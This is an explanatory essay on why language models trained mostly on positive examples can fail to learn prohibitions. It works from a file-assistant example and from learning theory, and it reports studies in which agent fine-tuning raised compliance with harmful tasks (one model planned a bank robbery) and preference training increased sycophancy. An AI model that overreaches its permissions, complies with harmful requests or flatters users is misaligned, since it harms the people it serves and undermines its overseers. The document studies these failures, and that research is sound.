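# How AI models generalise from training data that omit negative examples and prohibitions

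## What training examples show and what they leave out

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, coding tools and automated assistants, learn from examples. Developers adjust a model until its output resembles a very large body of text, rather than writing rules for it to follow. Most of that text is finished, acceptable work, such as published articles, working programs and checked answers. It seldom includes earlier drafts or rejected options, and it often doesn't mention which actions were prohibited.

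A trained model eventually encounters cases that its examples did not cover, and researchers call its behaviour in those cases generalisation. Generalisation matters more now that models work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves, because an agent can overreach, taking unauthorised actions in pursuit of its task.

Suppose a company wants an assistant to look after its office files. It takes a language model and trains it further on several thousand transcripts of filing tasks that its clerks have completed. In each transcript, a clerk receives a request and opens, renames and moves files until everything is in its place, without deleting any. Each transcript is a positive example, meaning a training item that shows something correct or acceptable.

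Suppose an assistant is trained on transcripts that contain no file deletions, and a user then asks it to tidy a folder that holds forty copies of the same scan on a full disk. The transcripts don't establish whether it should delete thirty-nine of them. They are consistent with the rule "never delete a file". They are also consistent with "delete only when asked", since no one in them asked, and with "delete whenever it helps", as long as deleting would not have helped with any of the recorded tasks. These rules can lead to different actions once a deletion would be useful or a user requests one.

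### Four kinds of omission

A negative example is a training item that a label, a comparison or a low score marks as something not to produce. The company's collection of clerks' transcripts contains none. Chemistry has the same problem on a larger scale. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, point out that most machine-learning models in chemistry learn from successful patented reactions, while collections of failed ones are scarce and often in formats that a computer cannot read. The training data therefore show many reactions that work and very little about where they stop working. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a review of the field, says the result is confident but incorrect predictions for molecules unlike those in the training data.

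A prohibition forbids a kind of act, whether or not any example breaks it. The rule "never delete client records" in a staff handbook covers deletions that no clerk has ever attempted, whereas a thousand marked examples of bad filing might not include a deletion. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that the data developers use to turn language models into agents consists mostly of demonstrations of harmless tasks in which no risky situation comes up. They trained several models on such data and then gave them harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, carried out 24% of the harmful web tasks before the training and 62% after it, while the share it refused fell from 32% to 8%. Part of that rise reflects greater competence, because a model has to be able to use a website before it can do harm with it. Another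 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused more of the harmful web tasks after training than before (13% against 3%) but still completed four times as many. In the coding tests, though, all five trained models refused less often after training.

Training examples that record only a finished product leave out the steps that produced it. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, observed that software engineers mostly write code by editing existing programs, while language models learn to write whole programs in one pass. They suggest this is because edit data is scarce, as public code archives hold the versions that programmers chose to save and little of the work in between. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, similarly treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought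 process. The filing transcripts record the clicks and moves but omit the thinking behind them.

Rejected alternatives are options that someone produced or considered for a task and then set aside. A clerk who considered deleting duplicates but archived them instead leaves the same transcript as a clerk who never thought of deleting them. In other cases, the alternatives were written down before they were discarded. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual procedure for training mathematical models, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and the developer keeps those that reach the correct answer and discards the rest. The discarded attempts would have become negative examples if the developer had kept them and marked them as failures.

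### Why the record has this shape

People write for readers who already know a good deal, so they leave much unsaid. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied this in the captions used to train models to connect images with words. Nobody captions a photograph of a dog and a cat by saying it contains no parrots, because that would make the caption needlessly long and the parrots seem oddly important. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions contain a negation that describes the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Collecting more such captions did not fix the models' weakness with negation, since people's captioning habits stay the same at any scale. Annotators did include the missing information when instructed to. Office work is probably similar, in that few clerks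 will write down a rule so obvious that every clerk knows it.

Developers then discard many of the failures that do get recorded. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a standard way to train agents, a capable model attempts many tasks, and only the attempts that pass an automatic check become training data. *Marathoner* (2026) ran 53,000 tasks through three agent programs and kept only attempts that passed every test, 40,820 in all. In *SKT* (2026), the model that generates the examples retries a failed task without seeing what went wrong, and a task it never solves yields no training example. This filtering therefore removes the hardest tasks as well as the mistakes.

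Filtering failed attempts out of training data can improve a model. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 25,000 recorded attempts at software repairs, 61% of them failures. A model trained on 5,000 successes solved 30.9% of a standard set of programming problems. Adding 5,000 failures without marking them as failures lowered the figure to 28.5%, because the model copied the errors too. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a similar gain on its harder tasks, where filtering halved the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, but almost no gain on its easier ones.

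The filter checks only the outcome. When Slinko and colleagues had another model judge each step, it labelled 4% of the steps in *successful* attempts as harmful to the task. It also missed most of the harmful steps in a sample that people had checked by hand, so the real share is probably higher. A positive example can therefore contain harmful steps that nobody has marked. If the company's only test is whether the invoices ended up in the right folders, a clerk who deleted something on the way would still pass.

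### The stages of training and what each can put back

Developers build a language model in stages, and the stages differ in what their data can contain.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full data and method behind a family of open models, describes repeating this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Text on that scale includes laws, staff handbooks and complaints about lost files, so pretraining can supply knowledge of prohibitions, and some worked steps where people wrote them out. It cannot make a prohibition binding, because a handbook's warning and a story about a clerk who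 ignores it are both just text to predict. Developers also filter out harmful content before training starts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which leaves less of this material to learn from.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction on a narrower set of data, in which each request comes with a response for the model to reproduce. The filing transcripts are data of this kind. This stage can restore intermediate steps, and Ettinger and colleagues did so for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, by training it on responses that include long passages of reasoning. It can also convey a prohibition by demonstration, if the company adds transcripts in which a clerk declines to delete a client's records and cites the rule. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning cannot use a negative example to show what to avoid, because it trains the model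 to imitate every response it is given. This is why the unmarked failures did damage in the experiment by Slinko and colleagues.

Preference training reintroduces rejected answers as negative examples by comparing them with preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Its predictions are then used to train the language model. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains directly on pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. These comparisons are relatively few. The recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's, has 150,000 pairs, compared with 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. A pair also doesn't record why one answer lost. A response that deletes a file might lose because deletion is forbidden,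 or because its wording was clumsy. Preference training can also teach unintended lessons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, the habit of going along with whatever the user believes, more than doubled in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after its preference stage.

In reward-based training, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Low scores turn the model's failures into negative examples, and the model also practises the steps because it has to get from request to result itself. Toniato and colleagues found that learning from failures can help when successes are rare. With 22 successful reactions and 748 failed ones, supervised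 fine-tuning on the successes left their chemistry model's accuracy at about 55%, while reward-based training that also used the failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, supervised fine-tuning did better, reaching 68.5% compared with 63.2% for reward-based training.

Reward-based training can directly enforce a prohibition only if the grader checks for violations and the model attempts one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that the method cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. It cannot directly penalise one either. For example, an assistant that never tries to delete a file during training receives no score for deleting files.

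### When the data do not decide

Several rules can give the same answers on every training example but different answers on a new case. The question is which of these rules the trained model follows on the new case, and why.

Testing on more data of the same kind does not help. Developers normally test a trained model on examples they have set aside, but the company's spare transcripts contain no deletions either, so a model that never deletes and one that deletes freely would both pass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the problem its usual name in machine learning. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test. The paper documents cases, from medical imaging to language processing, in which those models behaved very differently once in use.

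When the examples fit more than one behaviour, something else must determine which one the model learns, and an experiment on refusals suggests that the starting model and chance both matter. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took eight chat models that normally refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless datasets. Training on one of these, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, left refusals largely intact in seven of the models but markedly weakened them in the eighth, OLMo-2-13B. Runs with the same model and dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, yet their rates of compliance with harmful requests were typically 5 percentage points apart and in one case 26.

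Another candidate is a closure rule, such as "whatever is not forbidden is permitted", which sets a default for any case that no stated rule covers.

### A learned permission and a gap

If the filing assistant deletes the thirty-nine copies, that alone doesn't show whether its training taught it that deleting is allowed or left the matter unsettled. A model has learned a permission when its training pushed it towards treating an act as acceptable, as it would have if the transcripts had shown clerks clearing out duplicates and users thanking them. When nothing in its training settled the matter, the model has a gap. It still has to do something to continue the task, but what it does depends on its earlier training, the wording of the request or luck.

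Cao and colleagues studied a closely related ambiguity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After brief fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began to plan the robbery. The examples included no statement that robbing banks is acceptable. The model may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have kept the distinction but refused less. Counting refusals cannot show which happened, so the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to each original model and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

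The probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the last word of the request as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began, where the harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less of the original separation remained.

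These models, then, had not learned to group requests about bank robbery with harmless ones. It is harder to say whether they had learned a permission. Every instruction in a collection like Alpaca comes with an answer, so a model could have learned a general habit of answering whatever it receives, including requests about bank robbery. That habit would be a sort of permission, though nobody wrote it and no example states it. Cao and colleagues also caution that a probe shows what information a model's internal states carry, and that the model may not use that information.

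Hahm and colleagues report cruder evidence for the same conclusion. Their fine-tuned Llama agent refused none of the harmful web tasks in the test, but it refused all of them when they forced its responses to begin with "I can't", so the training had not removed its ability to refuse. However, its success on harmless web tasks also fell by more than half, which suggests that the prefix discouraged action in general as much as it revived a judgement about harm.

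The difference would affect how hard the problem is for the company to fix. One sentence in the instructions may be enough to stop an assistant that deletes because of a gap in its training data. If the assistant has learned that deletion is permitted, the same sentence has to counteract what it learned from every transcript in which a deletion went well.

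## What positive examples can and cannot settle in principle

The filing company could respond to the gap in its transcripts by collecting more of them. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied what a learner can work out from positive examples alone, usually assuming an endless supply of them with no mistakes. Even then, there are some rules the learner cannot identify. Whether it can depends more on how the possible rules overlap than on how complicated any one of them is.

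### Gold's model of learning from examples

The framework comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold defines a language as any set of strings, where a string is a finite sequence of symbols. The learner has a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives only strings from the target, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, and every string in the target appears at least once. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target, though it need not detect when it has reached that point. A collection is *identifiable in the limit* if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the strings.

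A string could also be a record of a filing task and what the clerk did about it, and a language could be the set of all such records that a given rule allows. The rules "never delete a file" and "you may delete duplicates" then define two candidate languages, and the second contains every record in the first.

If every candidate language in a collection is finite, a learner can identify the target from positive examples by guessing that it consists of exactly the strings seen so far, because the learner will eventually have seen them all. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in their account of Gold's results in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, note that any collection with a finite number of candidates is also identifiable. But Gold proved that if a collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify it from positive examples.

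Rules about how many files a clerk may put in one folder show why. The candidates are "at most n" for each whole number n, which allows the sizes 1 to n, and "no maximum". (Any collection with all the finite languages and an infinite one contains a chain like this.) *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) presents the proof as a procedure for defeating any learner. The learner is shown folders with one file until it guesses "at most 1", then folders with one or two files until it guesses "at most 2", and so on.

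From positive examples alone, a learner can get every finite limit right or get "no maximum" right, but no learner can do both. Suppose a learner sees only size 1 until it guesses "at most 1", then sizes 1 and 2 until it guesses "at most 2", and so on. If at some stage it never guesses "at most n", it goes on seeing sizes 1 to n forever, and it fails in a case where "at most n" is true. If it always makes the expected guess, it sees every size, so the truth is "no maximum", but it never settles on that answer because it changes its guess infinitely often.

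Johnson wrote the paper because cognitive scientists kept misreading this theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of the languages, so it doesn't show that complicated languages are unlearnable, as some thought. A learner that always guesses English learns English, and an infinite collection of languages is trivial to learn if no two share a string, because one example identifies the language. The theorem also covers every learner, whatever its biases, strategy or memory, although others thought it applied only to learners without biases. A bias only determines which targets the learner gets right. For language models, this means that no prior is enough to recover from positive examples every rule a developer might have had in mind, so the prior has to suit the rules that developers do have in mind.

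### The subset problem

The folder rules are hard to tell apart because each allows everything that the stricter ones allow. Suppose the true rule is "at most 20". A learner that guesses "at most 10" will eventually see a folder with eleven files and drop the guess, but one that guesses "at most 50" will never see a counterexample, because every folder that obeys the true rule also obeys the wider one. This is called the subset problem, or overgeneralisation. Similarly, "You may delete duplicates" fits every transcript from a company that forbids deletion, however many transcripts the learner sees.

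*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how an obvious method fails when the learner sees only positive examples. The learner goes down a list of candidate languages in order and keeps each one until an example contradicts it. If an earlier candidate contains everything in the target language and more, no positive example can contradict it, so the learner never reaches the target.

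A learner can guess the narrowest rule that fits the examples. This sometimes works, and in 1980 Dana Angluin established exactly when positive examples are enough. Each candidate language L must contain a finite set of strings, now called a tell-tale, that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of L. The learner also needs a procedure for listing these sets. Once it has seen all of L's tell-tale, it can safely guess L. The target contains the tell-tale, so it cannot be a proper subset of L. If the target is not L, it must therefore contain a string that L lacks, and that string will eventually appear among the examples.

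For example, suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is smaller than the multiples of 6. The learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. In the folder example, "no maximum" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of sizes has a largest member, n, and "at most n" already contains the set.

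The two deletion rules meet Angluin's condition. One record of an allowed deletion is a tell-tale for "you may delete duplicates", so a learner can guess "never delete" until it sees one. This relies on Gold's assumption that everything the target allows will eventually appear, which the company's transcripts may not satisfy. The clerks may have been free to delete duplicates but never had a reason to, in which case the learner would keep wrongly guessing "never delete".

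Even with Gold's guarantee, the learner cannot know how many examples it will need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next string may have odd length, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough to decide between the two languages.

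### What labelled negatives add

Gold also considered a learner that receives every possible string with a label saying whether it belongs to the target. With these labels, any countable collection (one whose members can be put in a numbered list) is identifiable. Every rule that someone could write down fits in such a list. The learner can use the same method that failed before, naming the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the target, and the labels eventually contradict each of them. Some are contradicted by an allowed string that they leave out, and those that are too wide are contradicted by a forbidden string that they let in.

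The theorem assumes that the labels eventually cover every possible string, which is far more than a developer can supply. A few negative examples do not have the same effect. A negative example rules out a candidate rule that is too broad only if the candidate allows it and the true rule does not. For the filing assistant, that means an example of a forbidden deletion.

### Producing valid strings without knowing the rule

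A language model has to produce more text like its training data, but it doesn't have to identify the rule behind that data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this task by keeping Gold's set-up, with infinite languages only, and asking the learner to output a new string at each step. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target language and has not appeared among the examples. They call this generation in the limit, and they proved that a single algorithm achieves it for every countable collection of such languages, including those for which identification is impossible.

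Their simplest illustration uses sequences of whole numbers with equal gaps, some continuing forever in one direction and some in both. No learner can identify the target sequence, because the examples can never establish whether it has a starting point. But after seeing 10 and 14, a learner can infer that 18, 22 and 26 belong to the target, because every candidate sequence that contains 10 and 14 also contains those numbers.

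Other collections offer no such safe core, so the general algorithm works differently. At step t it takes the first t candidates and discards any that the examples contradict. It then keeps each remaining candidate that is contained in every remaining candidate before it on the list. The candidates it keeps form a chain, each contained in the one before. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the target eventually enters this chain and stays there. The algorithm always draws its next string from the innermost language in the chain. Once the target is in the chain, that language is either the target or a part of it, so the output is valid even though the algorithm never identifies which language is the target.

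Countability is essential here. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025), a paper on larger collections, gives two collections that each allow generation but whose union does not. Memory also matters. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a collection of just three languages on which any generator fails if it remembers only its own previous guess. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of these results, uses the same three languages to show that when a generator's own outputs get mixed into its later examples, a deterministic generator that must always propose a language from a fixed list can fail even with unlimited memory. This case has some practical interest because developers now train models on text that other models wrote.

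### Validity and breadth

To keep its outputs valid, the algorithm may draw them from a smaller and smaller share of the target as examples accumulate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every method must have this limitation. An assistant built on their plan would eventually stop breaking the company's rule, but it might also stop doing many things the rule allows.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that the trade-off between breadth and avoiding invalid strings is mostly unavoidable. They define a generator as having breadth if the strings it can output eventually include every unseen string in the target. They proved that if a collection is not identifiable, no generator in a very large class can have breadth and also avoid invalid strings. The class includes anything that writes one token at a time, as language models do. The proof works because a generator with both properties would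 have an output range that matched the target exactly. A learner could then use that range to identify the target, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible for such a collection.

Kalavasis and colleagues eased the requirement by letting the generator miss any finite number of valid strings, but the task remained impossible for generators of this class that eventually settle on a fixed range. According to their account, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, then removed the restriction to a class of generators by constructing a collection from which no generator can generate with breadth. In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the target. With labelled negatives, both validity and breadth are achievable for every countable collection.

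### Checking outputs against correct examples

If a developer cannot be sure that a model follows the rule, a separate detector might catch violations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether such a detector could learn from correct examples alone. Their detector receives strings from the target, as in Gold's framework, and can check whether the model could output any given string. It must decide whether the model can produce anything outside the target, and it succeeds if its answer is eventually right and stays right.

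They proved that this is possible for exactly the collections that are identifiable in the limit. One direction is straightforward: a learner that has identified the target can check the model's outputs against it. For the other direction, they treat each candidate language in turn as if it were the model's set of outputs and run the detector on it. The detector flags every candidate that is too wide, ordinary examples eliminate those that leave something out, and the first candidate to survive both tests is the target. A working detector would therefore solve the subset problem, so it cannot exist where that problem has no solution. (The paper offers the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a collection where detection is impossible. That is a slip, since the smallest number seen identifies the target, but the proof does not depend on it.)

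Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection, and the method is simple. The detector classifies the model as sound until it finds a string labelled false that the model can output. It therefore works only if someone labels mistakes that this particular model makes. A monitor for the filing assistant would need labelled examples of wrongful deletions. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could work despite wrong labels.

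### Generating and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the two tasks without using Gold's model at all. They assume that training text is a random sample containing no errors, and they compare a language model with a classifier that answers the question "Is this a valid output?" The classifier's test is an equal mixture of valid strings from the training distribution and errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

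error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold, by comparing the share of its own outputs that fall above it with the share of real text that does. Roughly, a model that mistakes many errors for valid strings must be giving those errors some probability, so it will sometimes produce them.

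The bound is informative when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps anyone guess it. For such facts, the paper shows that the model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

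Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as harder than classifying it, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan find generation easier than identification. The results differ because Kleinberg and Mullainathan let the generator keep to a narrow part of the language, whereas pretraining pushes a model to match the whole distribution of its data, which leaves it little room to do so. The error bound applies only to models that stay well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise declining to answer, and that later training often makes models less calibrated.

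The bound is almost no help with the company's question about deletion. If the choice is to delete the file or leave it, there is one wrong answer for each right one, so the term |V|/|E| equals 1 and the lower bound falls to about zero. A separate theorem in the paper covers multiple-choice questions, but with two options it guarantees errors only if no model of that type could classify the answers correctly. That condition isn't met here, because a large neural network could easily represent either deletion rule.

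### How much carries over to real models

The obvious objection to Gold's theorem is that it allows an opponent to pick the most misleading order of examples, while the text used to train language models is closer to a random sample. The theorem also requires the learner to end up exactly right, but a model that is nearly always right would be good enough.

Angluin showed in 1988 that the collections no learner can identify from positive examples remain unidentifiable even when the strings are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that gives every string in the target some chance of appearing. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that, for such a collection, no learner can bring its probability of a wrong guess towards zero on every target and distribution, however large the sample. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results on detection also hold for random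 data. The learners in these results don't know how often each allowed string should appear. A learner that did know could treat a string's long absence as evidence that it isn't allowed.

Accepting approximate answers helps more, but it requires assumptions. In the standard theory of approximate learning, a learner has to be nearly right with high probability. B. K. Natarajan showed in 1987 that positive examples alone are not enough for this even with half-planes, the sets of points on one side of a straight line. Later researchers, whose work Kalavasis and colleagues survey, showed that learning can succeed if the examples follow a known or smooth distribution, or if the learner also gets unlabelled examples to use in place of negatives. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) similarly relaxes the theory of generation. It scores a generator by its precision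 and recall, roughly the share of its output that is valid and the share of the target that it covers. Because it also allows the examples to omit part of the target permanently, it matches the company's transcripts more closely than Gold's original model does.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that models do better in practice than the theorems imply. Kalavasis and colleagues cite work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained small GPT-style models on artificial grammars and measured the accuracy and diversity of the models' output. Kalavasis and colleagues take the results as a sign that real models can balance validity and breadth, though imperfectly.

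The impossibility theorems are weak evidence about any particular model and rule. They show that no learner can handle every rule in certain infinite collections, but a company is probably choosing among a handful of rules, and every finite collection is identifiable under Gold's assumptions. The possibility theorems also call for caution, because success "in the limit" may come too late to be useful. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) works out exactly which collections of any size allow generation, but notes that its theorem puts no bound on the number of examples needed.

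The subset problem remains despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on an opponent or an infinite list of rules. A model that had learned that anything is allowed would still pass a test on transcripts the company had set aside, even if the company had sampled them fairly and tolerated some errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an even smaller example, with two candidate languages and a user who chooses the first letter of the output. Both languages contain every string that begins with *a*. Of the strings that begin with *b*, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. Suppose all the examples begin with *a*, and the user asks for a string that begins with *b*. Under Gold's guarantee, an example that begins with *b* would eventually appear, but a real collection of data may never include one, just as the clerks' transcripts never include a full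 disk and forty copies of the same scan. The strings that begin with *a* don't show which language is the right one, but the model will still produce a string of odd or even length.

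## How absence from the data can count as evidence

Unlike Gold's learners, a learner that knows roughly what to expect can learn from what is missing. If clerks who were allowed to delete files would probably have deleted some, many transcripts without deletions are evidence that the clerks were not allowed to. Researchers call the absence of something expected implicit negative evidence. Its value depends on how the examples got into the data.

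### The size principle

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts from a few examples measure this evidence with the size principle. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) builds the principle into a general account of how people extend what they learn to new cases. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each candidate rule h. After seeing examples X, the learner multiplies this prior by the likelihood P(X | h), the probability that the rule would have produced those examples.

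Suppose each example is a random draw from the items that the true rule allows, all equally likely. If a rule h allows |h| items, it gives each of them a probability of 1/|h| and everything else a probability of zero. For n independent examples that all fit the rule,

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ.

When two rules both fit every example, the smaller one gains on the larger one each time. The odds between them are

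P(h₁ | X) / P(h₂ | X) = P(h₁)/P(h₂) × (|h₂|/|h₁|)ⁿ.

Suppose the filing company has one of two rules. The narrow rule allows ten kinds of action, such as opening, renaming and moving files, and the wide rule also allows deleting and overwriting. Every action in the transcripts is one of the ten that both rules allow. If all allowed actions are equally likely, each example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one, so it favours the narrow rule by a factor of 1.2. After ten examples the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and after 25 it is about 95 to 1. The wide rule becomes less likely even though no example contradicts it, because under that rule there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing 25 actions without any deleting or overwriting.

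The prior still matters. A learner that began by favouring the wide rule by 20 to 1 would still favour it by about 3 to 1 after ten examples, but would favour the narrow rule by nearly 5 to 1 after 25.

These numbers also depend heavily on the assumption that all allowed actions are equally common. If the wide rule gives the missing actions a combined probability q per example, and the rules otherwise agree, n examples without those actions multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 1/(1 − q)ⁿ. In the example above, q is 1/6. If clerks who were free to delete or overwrite files would do so only once in a thousand actions, 25 examples would shift the odds by less than 3%, and it would take about 4,600 to reach 95 to 1. *Another Look at Indirect Negative Evidence* (Clark and Lappin, 2009) bases its analysis on a similar assumption, a lower bound on the probability of each grammatical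 string. The learner has to get that bound from another source, because transcripts without deletions can't show how common deletions would have been if they were allowed.

A learner that relies too much on the size principle generalises too little. In a task called the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong to the same concept. Given 2 and 8, the size principle strongly favours "powers of two" over "even numbers", because there are far fewer powers of two. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people's answers on 255 sets of examples with those of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and fitted several Bayesian models to both. The Bayesian model that matched o1-mini best had no prior and simply maximised the likelihood, but it was the worst match for people. Given a single number,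 such as 15, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. An assistant that generalised like o1-mini would hardly go beyond its examples. However, these examples were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a model generalises from its training data, and newer models may behave differently.

### How the examples were chosen

The calculation changes if someone chooses the examples without regard to the rule. Suppose a supervisor draws actions out of a hat and tells the learner whether each is allowed, and all 25 draws happen to be among the ten actions that both rules allow. The draws and the supervisor's answers are equally likely under either rule, so the ratio stays at 1 however many examples there are. Psychologists call this weak sampling, as opposed to strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn only from what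 the rule allows.

In *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2009) tested whether people's beliefs about how examples were sampled change what they conclude from the same absence. They taught 22 adults an invented language with four verbs and three word orders. Everyone saw the same 96 sentences and learned which 72 were grammatical and which 24 were not. One verb never appeared in a word order that was usually correct with the other verbs.

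Half of the participants heard the grammatical sentences from an adult who always spoke correctly and the ungrammatical ones from a child who always made mistakes. The other half took a quiz, guessing whether each sentence was grammatical and then seeing the answer. The listeners overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of the quiz-takers accepted it. This difference makes sense because an adult's speech is a sample of the language, whereas a quiz can contain whatever sentences its author likes.

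Two statistical models differed in the same way. One estimated how often each verb occurs in each word order and rejected the missing combination. The other, a logistic regression classifier, learned separate weights for each verb, word order and combination of the two. Its training data had no examples of the missing combination, so the weight for that combination stayed at zero. The model accepted the combination because the verb and the word order had each usually been correct elsewhere.

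Most of the participants who took the quiz considered the missing word order grammatical, but they used it in only 20% of the sentences they had to write with that verb. How often a learner does something is therefore a poor guide to whether the learner treats it as allowed.

*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) reports the same pattern in a language with more flexible verbs and in another that tested contractions. However, when Hsu and Griffiths removed the ungrammatical sentences from the condition with the adult speaker, the difference was only marginally significant. That version is the closest to learning from positive examples alone, so the evidence is weakest in the case most relevant to the filing company. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) reports that people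 follow the size principle more often, though not consistently, when strong sampling is explicit.

The clerks' transcripts don't fit either kind of sampling well. Clerks mostly choose from the actions they are allowed to take, which resembles strong sampling, but they choose the ones that help with the task. They might never delete a file because deletion is forbidden, because it is never useful, or because they habitually do something else. Filtering could also explain the absence. If clerks were free to delete files but the company's checking program discarded every transcript with a missing file, no deletions would remain in the data, and a learner that assumed strong sampling would infer a prohibition that doesn't exist.

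### What next-word training does with an absence

A language model doesn't explicitly compare rules in this way, but its training does penalise some absences. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible continuation i a score zᵢ, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the actual continuation is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which is small when the model gave y a high probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score, which makes up the gradient, is

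∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i = y, and pᵢ otherwise.

Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the actual continuation and lowering the scores of all the others. Suppose an assistant reaches a folder of duplicates and gives "archive" a probability of 0.6, "move" 0.3 and "delete" 0.1. In the transcript, the clerk archives the files. Training then raises the score of "archive" in proportion to 0.4 (1 − 0.6) and lowers the scores of "move" and "delete" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1, even though nobody has marked deletion as wrong.

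The downward push is greatest on the continuations to which the model gave the highest probability. If it had given "delete" a probability of 0.5, the push would have been five times as strong. Similarly, in the Bayesian calculation, an absence counts for more when the missing item should have been common. Over many visits to the same context, the average push on a continuation is the fraction of visits on which it occurred minus the probability the model gives it. A model with enough capacity therefore comes to match the frequencies in its data. If clerks never deleted anything in that context, "delete" becomes very unlikely there, whether they were forbidden to delete or had no need to.

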